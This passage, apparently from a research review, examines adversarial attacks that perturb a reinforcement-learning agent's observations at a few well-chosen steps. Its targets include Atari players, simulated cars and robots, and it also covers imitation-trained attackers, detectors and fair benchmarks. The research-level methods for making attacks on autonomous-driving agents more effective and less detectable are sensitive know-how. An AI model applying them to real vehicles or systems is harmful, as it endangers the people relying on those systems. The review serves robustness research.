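Like an untrained antagonist, a new attacker tends to use up its budget too early. If it can attack four times and attacks at random on half of all steps, it has only a 1.8% chance of having any attacks left after 15 steps. But the unlimited attacker's episodes lasted 17 to 20 steps on average and nearly all ended in a collision, which suggests that the dangerous part of the drive comes around those steps.

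The attacker earns 0 for both a near miss and a harmless twitch, so the reward gives it no sign that it is close to causing a collision. Success in training can depend on a few lucky collisions early on. Against the TD3 victim in the left turn, the plain attacker reached a collision rate of 0.392 ± 0.229 over five random seeds, so some runs learned a good attack and others learned very little.

Both papers also update the forced acceleration on steps without an attack, which adds the noise that Mo and colleagues designed their decoupled attacker to avoid.

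### Imitating attacks that worked

Fan, Lei and Chang let a new attacker start from the experience of older ones. They build an "expert", a policy that copies successful attacks, in three stages:

1. Train several attackers with the method of *Less is More* in different scenarios, and record what they do.
2. Keep only the episodes in which the attack succeeded, and throw away many of the steps without an attack, which would otherwise swamp the rest.
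3. Train networks on these 250,000 samples to output the recorded decision when they receive the recorded situation. This is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning.

Each network outputs a normal distribution over decisions, with a mean and a variance. The attacks come from varied situations, so the expert uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which three networks process the same input and a fourth, the router, decides how much weight each one gets. One network can then specialise in, for example, dense traffic. Five such mixtures, trained from different random starts, form an ensemble. With $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ as the mean and variance from mixture i, the combined values are

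$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mu_i, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

The variance grows when the five disagree. Suppose three of them output a forced acceleration of 0.8 and two output −0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The combined mean is 0.24, but the standard deviation is 0.69. The new attacker is penalized for straying from the expert, and the part of the penalty that depends on distance is the squared distance divided by $2\sigma_*^2$. Choosing 0.8 instead of 0.24 adds a penalty of 0.33 here, but would add 15.7 if all five had agreed on 0.24. The attacker can therefore explore more freely where the expert is uncertain.

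The expert was weak on its own. With four attacks and a perturbation size of 0.05, it made the PPO victim crash in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges from a slip road. It used an average of 3.9 attacks when merging, so unused attacks don't explain the low rate. Doubling the perturbation size lowered the crash rate for merges to 8%, while a budget of seven attacks raised it to 53%.

An expert that attacks too early would produce this pattern, because larger perturbations are useless at the wrong moment, while extra attacks let it continue until later. Discarding the waiting steps could well cause the early attacks, since it makes attacks more common in the training data than they were. Fan, Lei and Chang don't report when the expert attacked, so this is only a guess.

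### Why the weight on the expert has to shrink

The new attacker trains with PPO, and its objective subtracts a penalty for differing from the expert:

$$\max_{\pi_{\mathrm{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\mathrm{PPO}} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{adv}} \,\|\, \pi_e\right)\right]$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO objective, $\pi_e$ is the expert, and β weights the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical.

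Early in training the penalty helps, because copying even a mediocre expert causes more collisions than attacking at random. Later it holds the attacker back. Fan, Lei and Chang prove that with a fixed β, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is always worse than the best possible attacker, unless the expert is itself the best. A small step from the best policy towards the expert barely lowers the collision rate, which is flat at its peak, but it noticeably reduces the penalty. Training therefore settles somewhere between the best policy and the expert.

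A one-variable example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the attacker chooses x, its performance is $1 - (x-1)^2$, and it receives a penalty of $\beta x^2$ for moving away from the expert at x = 0. The penalised optimum is x = 1/(1 + β). With β = 1, the attacker chooses x = 0.5 and its performance is 0.75. With β = 0.25, it chooses x = 0.8 and its performance is 0.96. It reaches the best performance of 1 only when β is 0.

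They therefore tie the weight to the attacker's recent results:

$$\beta = \eta\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(R^* - R_i\right)\right)^{k}$$

where $R_i$ is the attacker's return in one of the last K episodes, $R^*$ is the best possible return, and η and k are constants. If a collision earns 1 and $R^* = 1$, the bracket is simply the share of recent episodes without a collision. With η = 1 and k = 2, the weight starts at 1, falls to 0.25 when half the episodes end in a collision, and to 0.04 at 80%.

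This rule sets the weight by how far the attacker is from perfect, although the proof concerns when the attacker overtakes the expert. In merging, an attacker with a 32% collision rate would have twice the expert's 16%, but with these constants the weight would still be 0.46. If some episodes offer no chance of a crash, the weight never reaches zero, so part of the handicap remains.

### Did the expert help?

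The experiments covered the left turn and the merging task, with victims trained by PPO, SAC and TD3. Each attacker trained for 512,000 steps, more than 40 times as long as in *Less is More*, and every result is an average over five seeds. Attackers used the basic iterative method to create perturbations with a size limit of 0.05, and could attack up to four times in an episode of at most 30 steps. Without attacks, the victims crashed in at most 2% of episodes.

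Fan, Lei and Chang compared their method with a plain attacker that had no expert, and with two simpler ways of using the same expert. One subtracts the penalty from the attacker's reward, and the other sets a limit on the KL divergence. The table gives collision rates:

| Victim and task | No expert | Penalty in the reward | Limit on divergence | Shrinking weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 0.547 ± 0.097 | 0.535 ± 0.070 | 0.615 ± 0.115 | 0.637 ± 0.103 |
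| SAC, left turn | 0.723 ± 0.129 | 0.785 ± 0.010 | 0.768 ± 0.039 | 0.812 ± 0.039 |
| TD3, left turn | 0.392 ± 0.229 | 0.798 ± 0.005 | 0.782 ± 0.029 | 0.805 ± 0.006 |
| PPO, merging | 0.825 ± 0.006 | 0.762 ± 0.052 | 0.703 ± 0.022 | 0.825 ± 0.031 |
| SAC, merging | 0.698 ± 0.040 | 0.682 ± 0.029 | 0.698 ± 0.019 | 0.703 ± 0.025 |
| TD3, merging | 0.655 ± 0.033 | 0.597 ± 0.028 | 0.542 ± 0.053 | 0.560 ± 0.059 |

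They conclude that their method consistently outperforms the others, but it has the highest average in four of the six rows, ties with the plain attacker in one, and comes third of four against the TD3 victim in merging.

The gains are also uneven. More than four fifths of the total improvement over the plain attacker comes from the TD3 victim in the left turn. Without that case, the average collision rate rises only from 0.690 to 0.707. If the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, the gain against PPO in the left turn is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The loss against TD3 in merging is about three standard errors, so it is less likely to be chance.

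The expert didn't help in merging. The plain attacker already trained well and consistently there, which left little instability to fix, and the expert was poor at the task. In the left turn, where the plain attacker's results varied widely, all three expert methods trained successfully against TD3 and ended within 0.023 of one another, so having an expert seems to matter much more there than how its weight changes. Fan, Lei and Chang credit both the shrinking weight and the mixture-of-experts design, citing ablation studies, which remove one part at a time, but the paper doesn't show the results of those studies.

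### Which collisions count, and when an episode ends

*Less is More* rewards the attacker for any collision. Without an attack, the TD3 victim crashed in 20% of episodes, and the PPO victim crashed in 32% of episodes in light traffic. The attacker was therefore sometimes rewarded for doing nothing, and the collision rates under attack include accidents that would have happened anyway.

*Sharpening the Spear* rewards only collisions that result from an attack. That is a better target, but the paper doesn't explain how it determines whether an attack caused a crash. Counting only collisions on attacked steps would miss crashes the attack caused later, while counting every collision after an attack would reward attacks that had no effect. A cleaner test in a simulator is to replay the episode with the same random seed and no attack, and see whether the crash still happens. The choice matters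 little for the results above because those victims almost never crashed without an attack.

The delay between an attack and its effect is a bigger problem for the way training episodes end. Both papers reset the simulator as soon as the attacker has used its last attack, to avoid collecting steps at which it can't act. But a forced acceleration takes time to change the car's position. One second at 7.6 m/s² puts the car 3.8 metres ahead of where it would have been, which is less than a car's length. A second later, if the victim hasn't corrected its speed, the difference is 11.4 metres. If the acceleration used up the attack budget, the episode has already ended, and the attacker gets no reward for a crash that would have followed.

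With a budget of one, such an attacker would learn only from collisions that happen immediately. With a budget of four, it can still learn from delayed crashes if it keeps one attack unused, so the reset may teach it to make three attacks and save the fourth. The attackers in the table made about three attacks on average, though collisions that end the episode early would also explain that. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the effects of a slight change in acceleration often appear late, so they train a driving agent against an attacker that plans several perturbations in sequence.

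*STA* addresses this by letting the simulation continue for a fixed number of steps before ending the training episode. It counts any collision in that time as a success.

### Later attackers and a defence

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, kept the left turn and set a budget of five attacks in 30 steps. They removed the noise from waiting steps by giving the switch and the forced acceleration separate PPO objectives:

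$$J = J_{\mathrm{when}} + x_t\, J_{\mathrm{what}}$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the attacker attacks at step t and 0 if it waits. The forced acceleration now learns only from steps at which it had an effect. Wei and colleagues don't compare attackers with and without this change, so its benefit is unmeasured.

In their results, with the number of attacks fixed at five, the attacker crashed the SAC victim in 57% of episodes at a perturbation size of 0.03 and in 87% at 0.05. For the PPO victim, the rates were 82% and 87%. The number of attacks therefore doesn't fully describe an attack's strength, and for some victims a small increase in perturbation size makes the attack much more effective.

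The paper's main purpose is defence. Wei and colleagues train a driver and an attacker in turns. At most five steps in 30 contain an attack, so they store attacked and clean steps separately and draw half of each training batch from the attacked ones. They also penalise the driver if it responds too differently to the perturbed and clean versions of an observation. The resulting driver crashed in 3.7% of episodes at perturbation size 0.03 and 4.4% at 0.05, but in 38.7% at 0.07. It also drove about 15% more slowly than the PPO driver when nobody attacked. They don't make clear whether they trained a new attacker against the finished driver. A new attacker might find moments to attack that the original one missed.

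*STA* attacks driving agents in CARLA, a simulator with camera images, by delaying their inputs instead of perturbing them. The attacker chooses when to interfere and whether to delay the camera image or the speed and route data. The victim then receives that input as it was ten steps earlier. Delaying an input requires no gradients, so the attack is black-box. However, it is hardly sparse, because its budget allows 30 attacks in at most 50 steps.

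Its comparison includes delays at random steps, which the earlier driving papers lack. The PPO victim crashed in 6.8% of episodes without an attack, 4.0% with random delays to one input, 16.8% under a learned attacker that uses projected gradient descent, and 35.6% under STA. Against SAC, STA caused crashes only slightly more often than the learned attacker (18.2% vs. 16.8%), and against DARRL, a driver trained to resist perturbations, it caused them less often (18.6% vs. 32.2%).

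The gap between STA and random delays reflects more than timing, because STA also learns which input to delay. The test on a driver built around a vision-language model comes closer to isolating timing, since there STA delays only the images. Random delays caused no collisions with 30 attacks per episode, while STA caused them in 62% of episodes with 27. The gap may be this large because random timing scatters fresh images among the old ones, which lets the driver correct itself each time, whereas a learned attacker can delay images at many steps in a row. The paper doesn't report which steps STA chose. A baseline that starts at a random step and delays 27 images in a row would show how much of the gap comes from delaying images continuously and how much from choosing when to start.

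## How strong is the evidence that planned or learned timing beats simpler rules?

Researchers who plan or learn the timing of an attack usually claim that a few attacked steps are enough, that planning or learning needs fewer of them than a threshold rule, and that the saving is worth the extra preparation. These claims need different evidence. A comparison with an attacker who perturbs every step can show that few steps are enough, but showing that better timing is the reason requires a comparison with simple schedules that make the same number of attacks. Judging whether the preparation is worthwhile also requires measuring how much the attacker gains by attacking one fewer step.

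### What each attack needs and what its developers tested

| Method | What the attacker must know | Preparation | Computation per step | Victims | Baselines run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategically-timed attack | Victim's network | Trial runs to set β | One network pass | DQN and A3C, five Atari games | Attack on every step |
| Critical point attack | Victim's network, a danger score, game memory for Atari | 20 million frames to train a prediction model, 5 million to test it, trial runs to set Δ | 74 model calls in Atari, 603 in TORCS | A3C in two Atari games, DDPG in TORCS | Strategically-timed attack |
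| Antagonist attack | Victim's network | 8 million frames per robot task, not reported for Atari | One network pass | A3C in two Atari games, PPO on four simulated robots | Strategically-timed attack in Atari, none on robots |
| Minimalistic attack | Victim's action probabilities | Trial runs to set the entropy threshold | One query, and up to 400 more on an attacked frame | DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR, six Atari games | No other timing rule |
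| Deep-Attack | Victim's network | 10 million steps per game | One network pass | DQN, five Atari games | Uniform and strategically-timed attacks |
| ATS-O2A | Victim's network, a simulator that can save and restore | 100 episodes, trial runs to set the threshold | One network pass, and two simulated steps at candidate moments | DQN and A2C, five Atari games | Uniform and strategically-timed attacks |
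| *Less is More* | Victim's observations and actions, and a gradient | Under 13,000 steps | One network pass | PPO, SAC, TD3 and FNI-RL, one driving task | Attacks on every step |
| *Sharpening the Spear* | The same, and records of earlier attacks | 512,000 steps and 250,000 recorded samples | One network pass | PPO, SAC and TD3, two driving tasks | Three other learned attackers |

Most of these attackers also have to compute a perturbation at each attacked step. The minimalistic attack's 400 queries already cover this.

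The main weakness in this evidence is that none of these experiments included an attacker that picks random steps and makes the same number of attacks as the new method (last column). STA came close to this comparison on one driver, with 30 random delays against 27 learned ones, but it delays inputs instead of perturbing them.

The victims are also a narrow group, and some may be easy targets. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan and colleagues trained each driving victim for 14,000 steps and each attacker for 512,000. A driver with so little training may have weaknesses that a better-trained one wouldn't.

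### Why the headline counts can't be ranked

Some researchers count attacked steps per life, others per episode, and others as a percentage of all steps. Converting between these measures can change how sparse an attack looks. A Pong game ends when one player reaches 21 points, so an attacker who needs two steps per lost point, as the critical point attacker does, needs 42 for a whole game. If a game lasts about 1,250 steps, as Kos and Song's did, this is 3.4% of them, close to the 4% attack rate in one of the Pong cases in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Less is More* reports a similarly small count of 2.5 attacks per episode, but its attack rate is at least 8% because those episodes last at most 30 steps.

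Attack rates given as percentages are also hard to interpret, because a successful attack often shortens the episode. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, games became shorter as the attacker perturbed more frames. The 1% figure for Breakout assumes six attacks in a game of 535 frames, and Qu and colleagues don't say whether this is the length with or without the attack. If the attacked games lasted only 100 frames, six attacks would be a rate of 6%.

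The attackers also tune their thresholds on the victim, and the same threshold can lead to very different numbers of perturbed frames. With the same settings as the six-frame attack on the DQN, the single-pixel attacker perturbed 27 frames against a PPO victim. Qu and colleagues suggest that DQNs trigger the entropy rule less often because they output Q-values, which the researchers convert into probabilities with a softmax. The DQN's low count may therefore be partly due to that conversion rather than to the DQN being more fragile.

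The choice of perturbation method can matter more than the choice of moments. In Pong, Li, Pan and Cambria's learned attacker scored 0.98 with projected gradient descent and 0.15 with the Carlini-Wagner method, on a scale that combines success rate, attack rate and damage. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations were the weakest of the three types for almost every attacker and game. This weakness is a likely reason why learned timing only tied with the uniform attack in two of the Carlini-Wagner settings, since a well-timed perturbation has little effect if the victim still plays the same action. Sun and colleagues also used the Carlini-Wagner method but report that it fools the network on every input, so the method's effectiveness can differ between studies.

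### A few steps often do most of the damage

The evidence that a few attacked steps are enough is the strongest of the three, because several groups found this with different victims and perturbation methods. In the driving experiments, two or three attacks caused nearly as many collisions as attacking all 17 to 20 steps.

Li, Pan and Cambria give a useful example in Pong, where their unattacked victim scores about 18. Three cases show how weakly the number of attacks predicts the damage:

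| Attack rate | Share of attacks that changed the action | Victim's score |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 100% | −9.38 |
| 15% | 100% | −8.69 |
| 4% | 98% | −11.44 |

The attacker with the lowest rate did the most damage, as one would expect if most steps of a Pong rally are unimportant.

It is less certain how far this extends beyond these environments. A dropped ball, a fall or a collision is sudden and hard to undo, so an attacker only has to cause one. HalfCheetah, the simulated robot that can stumble and carry on, required more attacks than the other three robots. An agent that makes many small decisions, none of them critical, may require far more, and the studies above did not test such an agent.

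### Does better timing save steps?

Only Sun and colleagues count attacked steps for both a planned or learned attack and a threshold rule in the same setting. Their attacks needed fewer steps than the threshold rule in every task they compared, with a difference of a few steps in the Atari games and a wide margin in TORCS. But in TORCS the threshold rule was tested against a specially trained driver, and Sun and colleagues don't make clear whether the critical point attack was tested against that driver or the original one. None of these comparisons separates the effect of timing from the effect of which action the attack forces.

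Deep-Attack separates the two better, because all three attackers in each comparison use the same perturbation method. Across five games and three perturbation methods, the learned timing scored higher than the strategically-timed attack in 14 of 15 settings. On average, it beat that attack by 0.09 and the uniform attack by 0.12. These gains are modest for 10 million steps of training, especially since the attacker trained on the same measure, and each score is an average over only three tests. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean fewer attacked steps, because more damage raises it too.

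One result in the same paper supports the idea that the attacker learned something real about the game. Li, Pan and Cambria trained timing networks with one perturbation method in Seaquest and ran them with another. Five of the six mismatched pairs still scored above the strategically-timed attack, though some by only 0.01 or 0.02. If the networks had learned only where one method works, they should have done worse.

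The most informative comparison with a trivial schedule comes from Haroon and colleagues, whose learned attacker jammed the commands to the pendulum and the cart in a single block from the start. An attacker that always does this needs no training. When both attackers had to crash the machine in 95% of episodes, the learned one saved no jamming time.

On the quadrotor, by contrast, a single block of 80 ticks from the start caused a crash in only 91% of episodes, while the learned attacker caused one every time with an average of 18.9 ticks. The learned attacker again started almost at once, so its advantage presumably came from letting some commands through and blocking others. An attacker who can choose which command the jammed machine gets stuck on has more to learn than one who only has to start early. It is unknown whether this carries over to perturbed observations, because a perturbation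 normally lasts for one step and leaves nothing stuck.

### Is the saving worth the preparation?

If only computation matters, the critical point attack probably doesn't beat simpler rules. In Pong, it attacks four fewer steps per stretch of play, which saves four Carlini-Wagner optimisations, but it makes almost 5,000 calls to the prediction model over a stretch of about 67 steps. It therefore saves computation only if one optimisation takes more than about 1,200 network passes, without counting the 25 million frames used to train and test the model.

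Learned timing takes little compute to run, but training it takes millions of steps, which an attacker usually has to repeat for each game. A threshold rule needs some trial episodes to set one number. The training might be worthwhile for an attacker who expects to face the same victim thousands of times, but an attacker who gets one attempt and can't practise on the victim can't use learned timing.

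The case for learned timing is stronger if each attacked step has some other drawback for the attacker, such as risking discovery or using up a short period of physical access. None of the experiments measure such a drawback, and *Less is More* only assumes one in its efficiency score.

Developers who attack their own agent to find its weaknesses already have the simulator and the weights, and they don't need to hide the attack. Preparing a learned attacker is worthwhile for them if it finds failures that a threshold rule misses. The number of attacked steps matters to them mainly because a short attack makes it easier to see which moment caused the failure.

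### Are sparse attacks harder to detect?

Stealth is the usual reason for wanting few attacks, but the researchers who proposed these methods assumed that fewer attacks are harder to detect without testing this. Li, Pan and Cambria write that a detector would struggle to notice a small number of attacks and cite Sun and colleagues, who ran no detector. Qu and colleagues also expect defenders to be less likely to notice their selective attack, but didn't test this either.

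*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu, Sun and Huang, 2017) describes a detector for this kind of victim. A trained model predicts the next frame of a game from earlier frames and actions. The defender runs the victim's policy on both the observed and predicted frames, and raises an alarm if the two sets of action probabilities differ too much. The victim can then act on the predicted frame instead. In five Atari games, the method compared favourably with other defences, both in identifying perturbed frames and in the reward the victim earned under attack.

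Such a detector may easily notice a sparse attack. The frames before the attack are clean, so the predicted frame should be accurate. Threshold rules also pick moments when the victim strongly prefers one action, so a successful attack changes the action probabilities a lot. In a made-up Breakout example, the victim might give moving left a probability of 0.91 on the predicted frame and 0.03 on the perturbed one. Attacking a frame where the victim is nearly indifferent would produce a much smaller difference but also do less harm.

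How much sparse timing helps an attacker depends on what the defender does with the alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean frames, so a 400-step episode produces four false alarms on average. If a monitor only counts alarms, two attacked frames raise the total from about four to about six, which is within normal variation, whereas eighty would stand out immediately. Sparse timing helps little if the victim instead switches to the predicted frame at every alarm, because the victim can then block both attacks while making only about four unnecessary switches per episode.

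In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) train attackers under a limit on detectability, which they measure as the difference between the distributions of whole observation sequences with and without an attack. Automated detectors had much more trouble detecting these attacks than earlier observation attacks, and a small study with human participants suggested that people did too.

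Their measure is based on the KL divergence, which adds up over the steps of an episode. Under it, a few large changes can be more detectable than many small ones. If a sensor has random noise with standard deviation σ, shifting one reading by δ contributes

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

One shift of 3σ contributes 4.5, while 20 shifts of 0.3σ contribute 0.9 in total. In a game without randomness, the earlier screens and the action fully determine the next screen, so altering a single pixel produces a sequence the game could not generate. A defender would need a perfect model of the game to detect an attack this way, but the example shows that the number of attacked steps is a poor measure of stealth.

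### Reruns, hardened victims and robot policies

The strategically-timed attack is the only timing rule that several other groups have rerun, and the attack rates they found differ widely. No other group seems to have rerun the critical point attack or the antagonist attack, so the reported counts of one to five attacked steps come from one group's experiments.

Reruns matter because coding errors in this field spread from one program to another. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) examined the software behind several methods for training robust agents. They found that a mistake in an early program had carried over into all the later ones built on it, and that some published components were missing from the code.

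Tests on victims trained to resist attacks are rare. The defence of Wei and colleagues, which cut collisions sharply at small perturbation sizes, is one example. Li, Pan and Cambria retrained their DQN victims against their own attacker, using projected gradient descent, and then attacked them again. The table gives the retrained victim's score:

| Game | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner |
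|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| Fishing Derby | 31.3 | 30.1 | 10.3 |
| Boxing | 74.7 | 58.6 | 36.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,400 | 1,080 | 950 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,020 | 660 | 464 |

In Pong, the learned attack scored 0.98 against the original victim, which requires causing at least 96% of the possible loss, but it had no effect on the retrained victim. In Ms. Pac-Man, it still reduced the retrained victim's score by 35%. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations, which the victim hadn't trained against, did more damage in every game.

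These results don't show whether good timing still helps against a hardened victim, because the retrained victims faced neither a simpler schedule nor a newly trained timing network.

Andam and colleagues tested six kinds of robustly trained agents on simulated robots, and some still collapsed. The strongest attack reduced one HalfCheetah agent's score from 5,666 to −89, while another agent kept 4,111 of its 4,781 points. The attackers could perturb every step, so the experiment doesn't test sparse timing, but it shows how much a learned attack can depend on its settings. Andam and colleagues trained 432 versions of one attack with different settings against each type of agent, and found that the strongest settings for one agent were mostly not the strongest for another. They therefore used 2,328 learned attackers per agent in the full evaluation. Studies of sparse timing typically report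 one setting, so a learned attacker that loses to a threshold rule may have had the wrong settings.

Vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions, are a newer kind of victim. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes an attack that perturbs only selected patches of the image, with one round of the computation taking about 0.06 seconds. The paper doesn't address which steps to attack, and no published attack on these models seems to do so. Timing could work differently here because many of these models output a sequence of actions for each image, so one perturbed image may affect the whole sequence.

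*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) attacks driving models that take in video and text. It selects the frames whose content best matches a caption of the scene and perturbs them to make the model answer wrongly. This measures how important a frame is for understanding the video, not how much harm a wrong manoeuvre would do at that moment. Among attacks that control a simulated car over time, STA's test on a vision-language driver remains the closest to a test of learned timing on a newer victim.

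### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would give every attacker the same victims, the same perturbation method and size, and the same way of choosing the forced action, so that only the timing differs. It would report the victim's return under each attacker at the same budgets, for example one, two, three, five and ten attacks per episode. At least one victim should be robustly trained.

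The baselines should include:

- random steps, averaged over many draws
- evenly spaced steps with a random starting point
- one block of consecutive steps with a random starting point
- a threshold rule, with a threshold tuned separately for each budget on episodes that don't count towards the result

Without the block, a learned attacker could win just by attacking continuously, whatever moment it chose to begin.

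Every method should also get the same number of simulator steps for preparation, including threshold tuning. Learned attackers need a search over their settings for each victim, but it doesn't have to be as large as the grid Andam and colleagues used. When they tried random samples of 7 to 56 settings for one type of attack, the larger samples came closer to the strongest attacks from the full grid, though none beat them.

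The experiments in *Less is More* used 100 test episodes per attacker, too few to detect small differences. Distinguishing a collision rate of 90% from one of 94% at two standard errors takes about 370 episodes per attacker. The comparison also requires training each attacker with several random seeds, because two attackers trained the same way can differ by more than four percentage points.

Testing every possible timing in a small environment would show how far each method is from the best one. For example, in a deterministic 30-step game where the victim has two actions and an attack always makes it take the one it did not choose, there are 4,060 ways to time three attacks and 142,506 ways to time five. Trying every five-attack timing takes about 4.3 million simulated steps, roughly half of what Sun and colleagues used to train an antagonist for one robot task.

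If the game involves chance, the recursion with the remaining budget gives the optimum. On a grid with 100 positions, 30 steps and up to five attacks, it has to fill in 18,000 values, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. The score for each method is then the share of the possible damage that it achieves:

$$\frac{R_0 - R}{R_0 - R^*}$$

where $R_0$ is the victim's average return without an attack, R is its return under the method, and $R^*$ is its return under the best possible timing with the same budget. If random timing already reaches 0.8, the environment is too easy to tell the methods apart. If the threshold rule reaches 0.6 and the learned attacker 0.9, learning has found something that the threshold rule misses.

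Exhaustive search is impossible in a full Atari game, so researchers would have to use the strongest attack found by any method in place of $R^*$. This makes every method look closer to the optimum than it is, but doesn't change their ranking. Running a detector with a fixed false-alarm rate on the same episodes would show whether the attackers that perturb the fewest steps are also the hardest to detect.
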